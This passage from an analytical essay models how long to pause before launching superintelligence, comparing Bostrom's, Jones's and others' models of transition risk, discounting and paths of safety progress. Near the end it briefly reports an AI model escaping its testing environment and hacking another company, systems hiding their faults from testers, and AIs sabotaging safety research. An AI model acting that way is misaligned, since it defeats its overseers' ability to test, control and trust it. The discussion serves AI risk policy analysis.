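Sensitivity analysis is often used to find the inputs that deserve further study, which Saltelli and colleagues call factor prioritisation. A large Sobol index shows that knowing an input would help narrow the spread, but not that anyone can find it out. Straub and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, which research can reduce, from inherent randomness, which it cannot. The hazard of waiting also involves a disagreement about values, which fits neither category.

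In the grid, the hazard on its own contributes 22 percentage points to the spread. About 14 of these come from the difference between ordinary mortality and the two extinction hazards, 0.01% and 0.1%. The other eight come from the difference between the two extinction hazards, and better forecasts of wars and pandemics could reduce only that part.

Safety progress looks like a better target because it is a matter of fact and has the largest index, but it is very hard to measure. Gan notes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard. Amodei argues that research on current models is far more productive than earlier work. This argument supports a higher λ but, as Gan says, includes no number that a regulator could rely on.

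Part of the difficulty is that λ describes a change in risk, so estimating it requires at least two estimates of the risk itself:

λ = ln(earlier risk / later risk) / years between them.

If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four. With estimates made five years apart, λ could then be off by up to 0.28, nearly three times Binder's value. With twenty years between them, the possible error falls to 0.07, but most of the delays in question would be over by then. Using the same method for both estimates would help, because an assessor who overstated the risk by the same factor each time would still get λ right.

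For some decisions, it may be enough to know a lower limit on the productivity of safety research. Gan considers a regulator that wants to keep the monthly hazard from AI below about 1% and delay development by no more than 12 months. In Gan's scenario, safety research would have to cut the hazard of the final system by a factor of about 57, or 5.8 halvings. With all computing power devoted to safety research, this would take 17.2 months at the productivity Gan inferred from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Development can last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay, so meeting both limits requires at least 57% of that productivity. A lower figure would rule the plan out, but reaching 57% would not prove it feasible, because the laboratory also needs computing power for development.

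For some decisions, knowing how productive safety research is would add little. In a companion paper on dividing computing power, Gan considers a regulator that must commit to fixed shares before knowing which of 13 descriptions of safety research is true. In one version of the problem, the probability of catastrophe could be up to 5.9 percentage points higher than if the regulator had known which was true. Learning whether safety research also speeds up AI development would eliminate this gap, but learning whether the research is weak would not reduce it, because weak research makes every option more dangerous and barely changes which is best. The result covers a small set of possibilities and assumes that the information is free and perfect. It also concerns how to divide computing power, whereas the best length of a delay depends directly on λ.

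The initial risk is the easiest of the three inputs to study at present, because the systems that would create it partly exist and researchers can test them. Such evidence would be only modestly useful to someone concerned with extinction. In the base case, narrowing the initial risk from 10–90% to 40–60% reduces the spread in the best delay from 22 years to four, but a tenfold disagreement about λ would still change the date by more than a century. The same evidence would be more useful to someone who counts ordinary deaths. At a λ of 0.1, an initial risk of 10–90% allows anything from immediate launch to a 15-year wait, while 40–60% gives a wait of 7 to 11 years.

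## How much do value judgements change the answer?

With Binder's and Bostrom's numbers (an initial risk of 50% and about 10% yearly progress), the delay changes by about 30 years depending on whether one counts humanity's survival or the lives of people now alive. People who count only existing lives can also disagree about things like how much a distant year of life is worth. At the same risk and rate of progress, these judgements change the delay by less than five years. When research is much slower, they can change the answer from launching today to not launching within anyone's lifetime.

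### Counting years of life

Bostrom's model, as mentioned earlier, maximises the expected remaining life-years of people now alive. Their yearly death rate is 1/40 before a successful launch (m0) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m1), roughly the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If the launch takes place at time t, the expected number of remaining years is

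L(t) = (1 − e^(−m0t)) / m0 + e^(−m0t) × (1 − r(t)) / m1.

The first term is the time lived before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow on average. With transition risk falling at the rate λ, differentiating gives

dL/dt = e^(−m0t) × [1 + λr/m1 − m0(1 − r)/m1].

Inside the brackets, 1 is the time gained simply by being alive while waiting, λr/m1 is the gain from a safer launch, and m0(1 − r)/m1 is the loss from dying before a launch that would have succeeded. These balance when the risk has fallen to

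r* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ).

Research takes (1/λ) × ln(r0/r*) years to lower the risk to the stopping risk r*, as in the earlier formula for Bostrom's optimal delay. The numerator of the stopping risk is m0 in the basic model and m0 − m1 here. Since m1 is a thirty-fifth of m0, this change lowers the stopping risk by about 3% of its value, and research needs an extra 0.029/λ years to reach it. With an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, the best delay is 9.4 years instead of 9.1. The gap grows as research slows, to almost three years at 1% progress and 29 years at 0.1%, provided the risk is high enough for waiting to be worthwhile in both models.

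The next table gives Bostrom's results, with one correction.

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 0.1% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years | 58.1 years |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
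| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The web version of Bostrom's paper lists an optimal delay of 14.3 years for an initial risk of 95% and 1% progress, the same as for an initial risk of 80%. The two entries can't both be right, because research at that rate takes 17.1 years to bring the risk down from 95% to 80%, and another 14.3 years of waiting would still be best after that. The formula gives the sum, 31.4 years, and a commenter who recoded the model got the same figure. The entry for 95% is probably a copying error, and none of the other cells used here has a similar problem.

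Most of the delays are under ten years. At an initial risk of 1%, waiting is worthwhile only if research removes 99% of the risk each year, in which case the best delay is under two months.

### Three further judgements

This calculation values a year of life in the year 3000 as much as next year. It also assumes that life after a launch is no better than life now, only longer, and that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions in turn, keeping each change when he adds the next.

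Pure time preference means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400 years that people can expect after a safe launch have a present value of only 32.6 years, and the 40 years they can expect without superintelligence have a present value of 18.2. A safe launch is then 1.8 times as good as no launch, instead of 35 times.

Next, he makes each year after a successful launch twice as good as a year now, which raises the ratio to 3.6. Finally, he assumes extra life is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it. A life of x discounted, quality-adjusted years has a value proportional to x^0.74, an exponent based on studies of how people value length of life. Doubling a life then makes it 67% better, so a person would accept a gamble between dying now and living twice as long only if the chance of dying were below 40%. This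 assumption lowers the ratio to 2.6.

These ratios determine the highest risk worth taking if the only choice is to launch now or never.

| What the decision-maker counts | Value of a safe launch compared with none | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 35 times | 97% |
| With 3% discounting | 1.8 times | 44% |
| With life twice as good after launch | 3.6 times | 72% |
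| With diminishing value of extra years | 2.6 times | 61% |

When waiting is possible, the effect of the same changes depends heavily on the rate of safety progress.

| Initial risk and yearly progress | Years of life | With 3% discounting | With better life | With diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 90% progress | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |
| 50%, 50% progress | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
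| 50%, 10% progress | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, 1% progress | Now | 29.1 years | Now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, 1% progress | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |
| 80%, 0.1% progress | Now | 612 years | 122 years | 123 years |

The drop from 11.3 years to 6.7 in the third row depends largely on discounting. Without it, the centuries after a launch already outweigh everything else, so making them twice as good shortens the delay only from 9.4 years to 9.2.

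For the same reason, it matters little whether people would live for 1,400 years after a launch or for much longer. Commenters on the paper complained that the figure was arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily to illustrate the argument. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, assuming endless life instead of 1,400 years would shorten the 6.7-year delay by about a month.

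In the version with diminishing value, the best delay is 3.1 days when the initial risk is 20% and progress is 0.1%. The value curve is infinitely steep at zero, so a person who might otherwise die immediately gains a great deal from a first few days of life. Anyone who repeated the calculation from scratch three days later would wait about another three days, and so on. One commenter objected that the whole approach would postpone a launch for ever in this way. The simpler versions avoid this because the stopping risk is fixed and each year of waiting brings the launch a year closer. In the version with diminishing value, a decision-maker avoids it by counting the days already lived.

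### Why values matter most when research is slow

In the versions without diminishing value, a change in values affects the delay only by changing the stopping risk.

| Yearly cut in risk | Stopping risk, years of life | With 3% discounting | With better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 19% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% | 69% | 37% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 43% | 71% |

Discounting at a rate ρ changes the denominator of the stopping risk from m0 + λ to m0 + ρ + λ. When research removes 50% of the risk a year, λ is 0.69, so adding a ρ of 0.03 hardly matters. At 0.1% progress a year, λ is 0.001, and the same ρ more than doubles the denominator, cutting the stopping risk from 93% to 43%. Research then takes 612 years to reduce the risk from 80% to 43%, whereas at 10% progress it would take six years.

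For people now alive, a delay of 612 years is practically the same as never launching. At a death rate of 2.5% a year, a person has about a one in four million chance of living to see the launch, compared with about 5% for the 122-year delay. The prospect of a launch in 612 years adds less than a millionth of a second to a person's expected discounted life, relative to never launching. The large numbers in the slowest rows therefore show that someone with these values should not launch soon, but they give almost no information about which century would be best.

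By contrast, the choice between launching now and waiting is important in these cases. Two people who agree on every fact could each regard the other's choice as a disaster because they discount the future differently. At an 80% risk, someone who discounts at 3% expects 18.2 discounted years of life without a launch and 6.5 with an immediate one. Someone who does not discount expects 40 years without a launch and 280 with an immediate one.

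### Why discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay

If life after a launch is no better than life now, discounting always lengthens the delay. The benefit of success comes mostly in later centuries, which discounting makes almost worthless, while a failed launch would take away years in the near future.

If life after a launch is better, discounting also gives a reason to hurry, because an impatient person wants the better life to begin soon. Which effect is stronger depends on the rate of safety progress as well as on how much better life would be. If a year after launch is worth Q times a year now, the stopping risk is

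r* = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/Q] / (m0 + λ + ρ).

As the discount rate, ρ, rises, the stopping risk moves towards 1 − 1/Q. An extremely impatient person cares only about the next moment and launches if a 1 − r chance of a life Q times as good is better than their current life. If life after launch is twice as good, that person accepts any risk below 50%. At 10% progress, a patient person's stopping risk is about 19%, so discounting raises it and brings the launch forward. At 0.1% progress, the patient person's stopping risk is about 95%, so discounting lowers it and postpones the launch.

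Bostrom's results for three discount rates, all with life twice as good after launch, show both effects.

| Discount rate | Delay from 50% risk, 10% progress | Delay from 80% risk, 0.1% progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 7.7 years | 20 years |
| 3% | 6.7 years | 122 years |
| 5% | 5.7 years | 203 years |

Setting the derivative of the stopping risk to zero shows that discounting shortens the delay when λ(Q − 1) is greater than m0 − m1. If life becomes twice as good after launch, this happens when research removes more than about 2.4% of the risk a year. If research removes 10% a year, life after launch needs to be only 1.23 times as good, but if it removes 0.1% a year, life needs to be 25 times as good.

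Even an unlimited improvement in life would not always justify an immediate launch. With 3% discounting, a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, the best delay is 6.7 years if life becomes twice as good, 4.1 years if it becomes ten times as good, and never less than 3.6 years however good it becomes. Once the improvement is large enough, increasing it further strengthens the reasons to launch sooner and to reduce the risk first about equally, so the best delay barely changes.

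In that limit, the life-years model becomes the basic model with the discount rate added to the hazard. Discounting can therefore greatly shorten the delay for someone concerned with humanity's whole future. With Binder's numbers for humanity, the best delay from an initial risk of 50% is 39 years. If a win loses 3% of its value for each year it is postponed, the best delay falls to 7.5 years. Even a discount rate of 0.1% shortens it to 32 years. The long delays on the impersonal view depend on valuing a future that begins decades later almost as much as one that begins now.

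### Whose remaining years?

Many people have far more or far less than the average of 40 years left to live. In Bostrom's simplest version, with an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress, the best delay is 12.7 years for someone with 60 years left and about four months for someone with ten. People in poor health or with a low standard of living also have a reason to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose.

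A policy for everyone has to weigh these interests against each other. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off (prioritarianism) would make the best launch date earlier, since people who are old, ill or poor gain most from an early launch. The effect of concern for relatives is less clear, because grandparents may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people also want their parents to live.

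What Bostrom calls the "full cup" view leads to the opposite conclusion. It holds that a life of about seventy years is complete and further years add little. On this view, a successful launch would be worth less, and the young would have the strongest claim to protection because they have not yet had their seventy years. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and isolation that often come with it. In a study he cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value staying alive, but not that they would want another thousand years.

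### When the benefit is wealth

In Bostrom's model, success brings longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) considers an AI whose main benefit is economic growth, and finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. The decision also differs from Bostrom's, because society chooses how long to run a dangerous AI. Each year of use carries some risk of extinction, so running it longer brings both more wealth and more risk.

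Suppose the AI raises consumption by g a year and carries a yearly extinction risk of δ. Jones shows that society should keep using it until

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is currently about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on a parameter, γ, which measures how sharply the benefit of extra consumption diminishes. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit that no amount of wealth can exceed.

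Jones assumes growth of 10% a year.

| γ | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 1%, raising γ from 1 to 3 shortens the best period of use from 40 years to less than two and a half. Above a yearly risk of 1.7%, a sixth of the growth rate, the AI is too dangerous to use at all, so at 2% γ makes no difference. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures as illustrations, so the table shows how sensitive the answer is but not which answer is right.

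Jones also considers a single decision to adopt AI permanently, with all the risk at the start. In one version, the AI makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. If γ is 2, that is worth accepting an extinction risk of at most 7.1%. Wellbeing has an upper limit of 7, in units where the average American today is at 6, so infinite wealth would raise that person's wellbeing by only a sixth.

Longer life raises the acceptable risk much more. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the highest acceptable risk in the same case rises from 7.1% to 30%. With 10% growth instead of infinite wealth, it rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones explains that deaths prevented and deaths risked are "in the same units", so the diminishing value of wealth does not affect how they compare.

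The discounting formula from Bostrom's model gives almost the same answer. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest acceptable risk is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ). With Jones's death rates and a net discount rate of 1%, this is 25%, and greater wealth accounts for the rest. The large acceptable risks in both models therefore come mainly from the assumption that AI would greatly extend life.

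In Jones's model, too, a lower discount rate can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk. With infinite wealth and γ at 2, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect mortality, because more of the future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because future generations would also live longer.

Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes the AI safer, although he notes that it could justify a delay. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, adds this possibility and 2% yearly growth without AI. Growth from other sources makes the gamble less attractive. In one case with γ close to 1, it reduces the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

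Houlden then considers a six-month pause before using an AI that would bring 30% growth, assuming the pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause can raise the discounted value of the future by as much as 3.27%, but in many cases it lowers that value by around 0.4%. It is worthwhile only if wealth loses its value slowly and either the discount rate is low or the pause achieves the larger reduction in risk.

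When Houlden lets the length of the pause vary, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% for each year of waiting, the results include a 5-year pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6% and a 13-year pause that lowers it to 0.27%. Lower discount rates give much longer pauses. In the original results, many combinations of values justified no pause at all, but Houlden later found that the code had settled on local rather than global optima. A corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases, so the cases with no pause are weak evidence against waiting. The same problem arises with the stopping rule, where a short wait can look worse than none even when a long one would be better.

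### Launching at a one in three risk

The commenter who found the error in Bostrom's table also raised a more serious objection. With an initial risk of 50% and 5% yearly progress, the optimal launch date in the life-years model is 8.8 years away, when the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. A few more decades of research would make that chance small.

For a person alive today, the early launch gives the longest life expectancy, 774 years. Waiting 40 years would cut the risk to 6%, but most people would die first, and life expectancy would fall to 507 years. For humanity as a whole, the early launch is a bad choice because, with Binder's extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, it gives a 68% chance of a win, compared with 92% for a launch after 64 years. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of even a few percent could be a rational gamble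 for humanity.

The commenter's argument starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the fraction of the population a launch is expected to kill. On this reading, a 32% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 32% of people. Most people would refuse to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the 32% chance of extinction is worse still, since the survivors of a partial catastrophe could have descendants. Jones's model also treats the two cases as equivalent, and he acknowledges that many people instinctively disagree, which could justify a lower limit on risk.

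Bostrom answers that deliberately killing people may be wrong for reasons that do not apply to letting technology advance, even if expected deaths are equal. That is a fair reply to the comparison with killing a third of humanity, but it does not explain why the end of all future generations should be given no weight.

Bostrom's main reply to that point is that the paper only works out what follows from one moral view, which he would not endorse as the whole truth but thinks deserves a voice, like a party in a parliament. Several commenters found this unconvincing because the paper often states its conclusions without repeating that they depend on this view. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent. Häggström is 58, so on Bostrom's account his own interests should favour an earlier launch than the average person's, but he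 fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Bostrom also points out that people die under the status quo, so a person who waits to avoid a 32% risk will still die. This reply is strong as long as only superintelligence can greatly extend life. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best delay would rise from 9.4 years to 15.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. Bostrom accepts that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the interests of those now alive would favour a much slower pace.

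Finally, he means the numbers to illustrate general patterns and advises readers not to dwell on the exact values. But the general result does not depend on fine details. In the same case, the 32% risk at launch becomes 23% with 3% discounting and 37% if life after launch is also twice as good. In any version that counts only existing lives and uses similar rates of death and progress, the optimal launch carries a substantial chance of extinction.

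A small concern for future generations would change the result considerably. The same commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and 10% progress, the delay would grow from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. In the disputed case, the delay would grow from 8.8 years to almost 22, the risk at launch would halve from 32% to 16%, and people would still expect to live for nearly 700 years.

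## What if safety progress is not a steady percentage?

The basic model assumes that research removes the same percentage of the remaining transition risk every year. Nobody has shown that safety research works this way. Researchers may solve the easy problems first and then slow down, or they may learn little until they can study the system they plan to launch. With an initial risk of 50% and an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, a steady percentage gives a best delay of 39 years. Other paths of safety progress that start at about the same speed give best delays ranging from 10 to 63 years.

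### Four paths from the same initial risk

Published models differ on how safety improves over time. Binder uses a steady percentage, as does Bostrom in his simpler versions, while McAleese uses a straight line. Gan applies a steady percentage to the cumulative hazard instead of the probability.

The table compares four possibilities. In three of them, the risk initially falls by five percentage points a year. In the fourth, which has a floor, it initially falls by four points a year, because research can remove only 40 of the 50 points, however long it continues.

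| Path | Transition risk after t years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 50% − 5t percentage points | 0% | 0% |
| Steady percentage | 50% × e^(−0.1t) | 18% | 2.5% |
| Diminishing returns | 50% / (1 + t/10) | 25% | 12.5% |
| Floor of 10% | 10% + 40% × e^(−0.1t) | 25% | 12% |

The stopping rule, to wait while research removes more risk per year than μ(1 − r), gives these delays.

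| Hazard of waiting (per year) | Straight line | Steady percentage | Diminishing returns | Floor of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 years | 62 years | 216 years | 61 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 39 years | 63 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 10 years | 17 years | 15 years | 16 years |
| 2.5% | 10 years | 9 years | 7 years | 8 years |

Diminishing returns shorten the delay when the hazard is high and lengthen it when the hazard is low. At a hazard of 2.5% a year, waiting for research that is slowing down is too dangerous, so the society launches sooner and accepts a risk of 30% instead of 20%. At 0.1%, further reductions in risk are still worth waiting for after 40 years, but they take much longer to achieve. The society waits longer but still launches at a risk of 6.8% instead of 1.0%, and its chance of success falls from 95% to 87%.

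With y standing for 1 + t/10, the best delay under diminishing returns solves

y² − r0y = r0/(10μ).

With diminishing returns, the optimal delay is roughly proportional to 1/√μ when the hazard μ is low, so a tenfold fall in the hazard makes the delay about three times as long. With a steady percentage, the same fall adds only 23 years. Disagreements about the extinction hazard therefore matter much more if research has diminishing returns. The estimates of non-AI extinction risk collected earlier range from the conference survey's 0.19% a year down to the superforecasters' 0.0002% for engineered pathogens. They give delays of 33 to 101 years with a steady percentage and 44 to almost 1,600 years with diminishing returns.

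A floor has the opposite effect. It hardly changes the date but greatly changes the outcome. A floor of f shortens the delay by

(1/λ) × ln[r0(1 − f)/(r0 − f)],

which is 1.2 years for a floor of 10%, whatever the hazard. Waiting cannot remove the last ten points, so they give no reason to wait longer. They do slightly reduce the loss from waiting, since a launch is less likely to succeed. At a hazard of 0.1%, the society launches at a risk of 10.9% instead of 1.0%, and its chance of success is 86%. A floor brings the launch forward substantially only if it makes up most of the initial risk. With a floor of 40%, the society would launch after 28 years at a risk of 41%. It would do so because the basic model gives no value to a future in which nobody ever launches, an assumption that is much harder to accept when the risk can never become small.

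People living through the wait would struggle to tell a floor on risk from diminishing returns. For the first 30 years, the risks on the two paths differ by at most about 1.3 percentage points, which is far too little to measure. But at a hazard of 0.1%, the optimal launch is after 38 years on one path and after 25 more years of research on the other.

### Can progress follow a straight line?

In McAleese's own linear case, which is slower than the one in the table, research lowers a 50% risk by one percentage point a year until the risk is gone. The yearly loss from waiting rises from half the hazard to the whole hazard as the system becomes safer. If the hazard is below 1% a year, the gain from research exceeds the loss throughout, and the society should wait the full 50 years. If it is above 2%, the loss is greater from the start, and the society should launch now. Between those values,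 the best delay is 1/μ − 50 years, where μ is the yearly hazard, or about 17 years at a hazard of 1.5%.

This makes the optimal delay almost all or nothing. Every extinction hazard discussed so far is well below 1%, so each gives the same 50-year delay, whether Ord or the superforecasters are right. Ordinary mortality, at 2.5%, gives no delay.

A straight-line fall in risk is hard to defend all the way to zero. It implies that cutting the risk from 50% to 49% takes as long as cutting it from 2% to 1%, although the first step removes a fiftieth of the remaining danger and the second removes half. One possible defence is that the remaining problems will be harder, but a growing number of researchers, working on systems that increasingly resemble the final one, will keep progress steady.

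Under a simple version of diminishing returns, halving the risk always requires doubling the total safety research done so far. If researchers do the same amount each year, and have already done ten years' worth, the risk follows the diminishing-returns path in the table. If the total grows by a steady percentage, the risk falls by a steady percentage too. For the risk to follow McAleese's straight line, the total would have to grow by about 2% in the first year, reach 25 times its starting level by year 48, and double in the year after that. Eliminating the last percentage point of risk would require an infinite amount of research.

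Assuming a steady percentage is already fairly optimistic, because it requires research to grow exponentially throughout the wait. That is plausible for a few years, while computing power is growing quickly and AI systems do more of the work, but less plausible over the four decades of the base case.

### Two estimates fit many shapes

Forecasters sometimes give one risk for a fast launch and another for a slow one. We can calculate an average rate of safety progress from the two figures, but not how that rate varies during the delay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives such a pair in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if companies and countries keep racing, and puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% under Plan A, which slows development for about a decade.

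If we take "more likely than not" to mean 50%, the lowest value it allows, the risk is 50% today and 15% after ten years. All four shapes can pass through both points.

| Path from 50% to 15% in ten years | Best delay at a 0.1% hazard | Risk at launch | Best delay at a 2.5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 14 years | 0% | 14 years |
| Floor of 10% | 22 years | 10.4% | 7 years |
| Steady percentage | 34 years | 0.8% | 9 years |
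| Diminishing returns | 43 years | 4.5% | 6 years |

For someone concerned with extinction, the assumed shape of safety progress changes the optimal delay by a factor of three, even though everyone agrees on the risk today and in ten years. For someone who counts ordinary deaths, the optimal delay ranges from 6 to 14 years. Most of the difference comes from the risk after year ten, which the estimates for today and year ten don't cover.

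As with Lifland's estimates, some of the fall probably comes from Plan A's other measures, not the extra years. If so, waiting alone produces a flatter path than any of the four in the table.

### Why a short pause might achieve little

In all the paths so far, the largest gains come at the beginning, so the first year of a pause is the most valuable. There are several reasons to think the largest gains could come later instead.

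A good outcome may require solving several problems. Suppose there are four, each with an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if the society launches today, and research lowers each risk at a rate of 0.1 per year. A launch today would have a 6.25% chance of avoiding all four catastrophes. The first year of research adds 2.7 percentage points to that chance, and the eighth adds 4.2, because solving one problem achieves little until the others are nearly solved.

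This effect occurs only when the risk is high. With n such problems, the yearly gain in the chance of success grows only until the risk from each problem has fallen to 1/n. The chance of overall success is then (1 − 1/n)^n, which is 32% for four problems and never more than 37%. Someone who thinks the total risk today is below 63% therefore cannot use this argument, at least if the problems are independent and equally hard. The effect also gives no reason to stop waiting early and launch, because the stopping rule compares the hazard with the proportional growth in the chance of success, which is fastest at the start. At a hazard of 0.1%, the best delay with four problems is 53 years.

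Other arguments rely on a benefit that arrives only after a long wait. People with genetically enhanced intelligence might be much better at safety research, but they would first have to grow up. Humanity might also reach a point where its institutions can judge the risk well enough to keep AI on hold for as long as necessary. Progress toward that point might achieve little until the last step, which would be worth a great deal.

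Kokotajlo expects a late jump of a different kind. He thinks a decade probably would not be enough if only humans did the research. But if the decade produced trustworthy AI researchers of about human ability, a billion of them thinking a hundred times as fast as people could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. He considers three months far too short. A misaligned system that understands its situation could hide its faults until it was too late, so fast trial and error would miss the failures that matter most. Developers would probably also have to stop and restart some training several times, and making a system safe may itself take time.

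Suppose, as an extreme case, that the risk stays at 50% for ten years and then drops at once to 15%. With a hazard of 2.5% a year, launching today gives a 50% chance of success, a five-year pause gives 44% and a ten-year pause gives 66%. A pause shorter than ten years only adds danger, unless it ends so close to the drop that people can see it coming and decide to keep waiting. The ten-year wait is worthwhile at any hazard below 5.3% a year. Following a rule that compares launching now only with waiting a moment longer would still mean launching immediately, because next month's research removes no risk.

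The size of the jump is speculative, and it depends on people recognising it when it comes. People who ask AI systems to solve the problem still have to judge the answers, and such systems may produce convincing work more easily than correct work. The AI Futures Project also worries about AIs becoming able to sabotage research and align their successors to themselves.

### A burst of progress once the system exists

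Bostrom expects a jump too, but he places it when developers can first build the system. Until then, safety researchers can study only its predecessors. Afterwards they can run the real system under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails and use its abilities to speed up their work. The easiest discoveries come first, so progress then slows again.

In his multiphase model, Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ready to deploy, and Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after that. He does not separate AGI sharply from superintelligence. Research lowers the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for five more years, and 2% after that. It removes 48% of the risk in the first 16 months, but at the 5% rate it removes less than a quarter of what remains over the next five years.

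The table shows his best pauses, counted from when AGI becomes available. The headings give today's risk, which Phase 1 reduces before the pause begins.

| Phase 1 | Later progress in the pause | 5% risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, AGI is ready now | 5% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| None, AGI is ready now | 10% a year | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 4.1 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
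| 5 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| 20 years at 10% a year | 10% a year | None | None | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same three lengths recur because progress slows abruptly after 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years. At each point the stopping risk jumps, so a society that was right to wait the day before may now be right to launch. In the basic model, with AGI ready now, an initial risk of 50% and the slower of the two later rates, the stopping risks are as follows.

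| Part of the pause | Risk at the end | Stopping risk at a 2.5% hazard | Stopping risk at a 0.1% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 35% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Next year | 26% | 8% | 0.3% |
| Next five years | 20% | 33% | 1.9% |
| Afterwards | Falls by 2% a year | 55% | 4.7% |

With ordinary mortality as the hazard, the society waits through the first 16 months and then launches, because the risk has fallen to 26%, below the new stopping risk of 33%. Bostrom finds the same 1.3-year pause, although his calculation also discounts the future. With a hazard of 0.1%, the society keeps waiting for 78 years, until the risk has fallen to 4.7%. The burst therefore leads to a short pause only for someone who counts ordinary deaths. For someone concerned with extinction, the burst removes about half the risk, and slow research has to provide the rest of the reduction.

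Bostrom then lets the decision-maker change the length of Phase 1 as well. Safety progress is faster after AGI exists, so it is often best to reach that point as soon as possible and wait there, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the last row of the pause table, with an initial risk of 50%, AGI arrives in 20 years by default and launch follows after a pause of 3.6 months. If the society can develop AGI as fast as it likes, the best plan is to launch about four years from now.

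The faster plan allows sixteen fewer years of research, which raises the risk at launch from 4% to about 19%. On Bostrom's assumptions, people now alive still gain, because most of them would live to see the launch. But with an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year, the faster plan lowers humanity's chance of a win from 94% to 80%.

The strategy also assumes that a finished system is harmless as long as nobody deploys it, which already looks doubtful. The interview with Kokotajlo describes how an OpenAI model, looking for the answers to a test, broke out of its testing environment and hacked another company. A more capable system could do far more damage during the months meant for studying it. Bostrom himself warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

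### If the death rate changes during the pause

The hazard of waiting may also change when AGI becomes available, and Bostrom thinks it is more likely to rise than fall. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons, control swarms of drones or undermine political institutions, and the stakes could push great powers towards war. Medical advances would reduce deaths more slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials and then reach billions of people.

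He calculates the best pause for three death rates. The table covers the case in which AGI is ready now and later progress is 5% a year.

| Yearly death rate during the pause | 20% initial risk | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles, to 1 in 20 | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5.6 years |
| Stays at 1 in 40 | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
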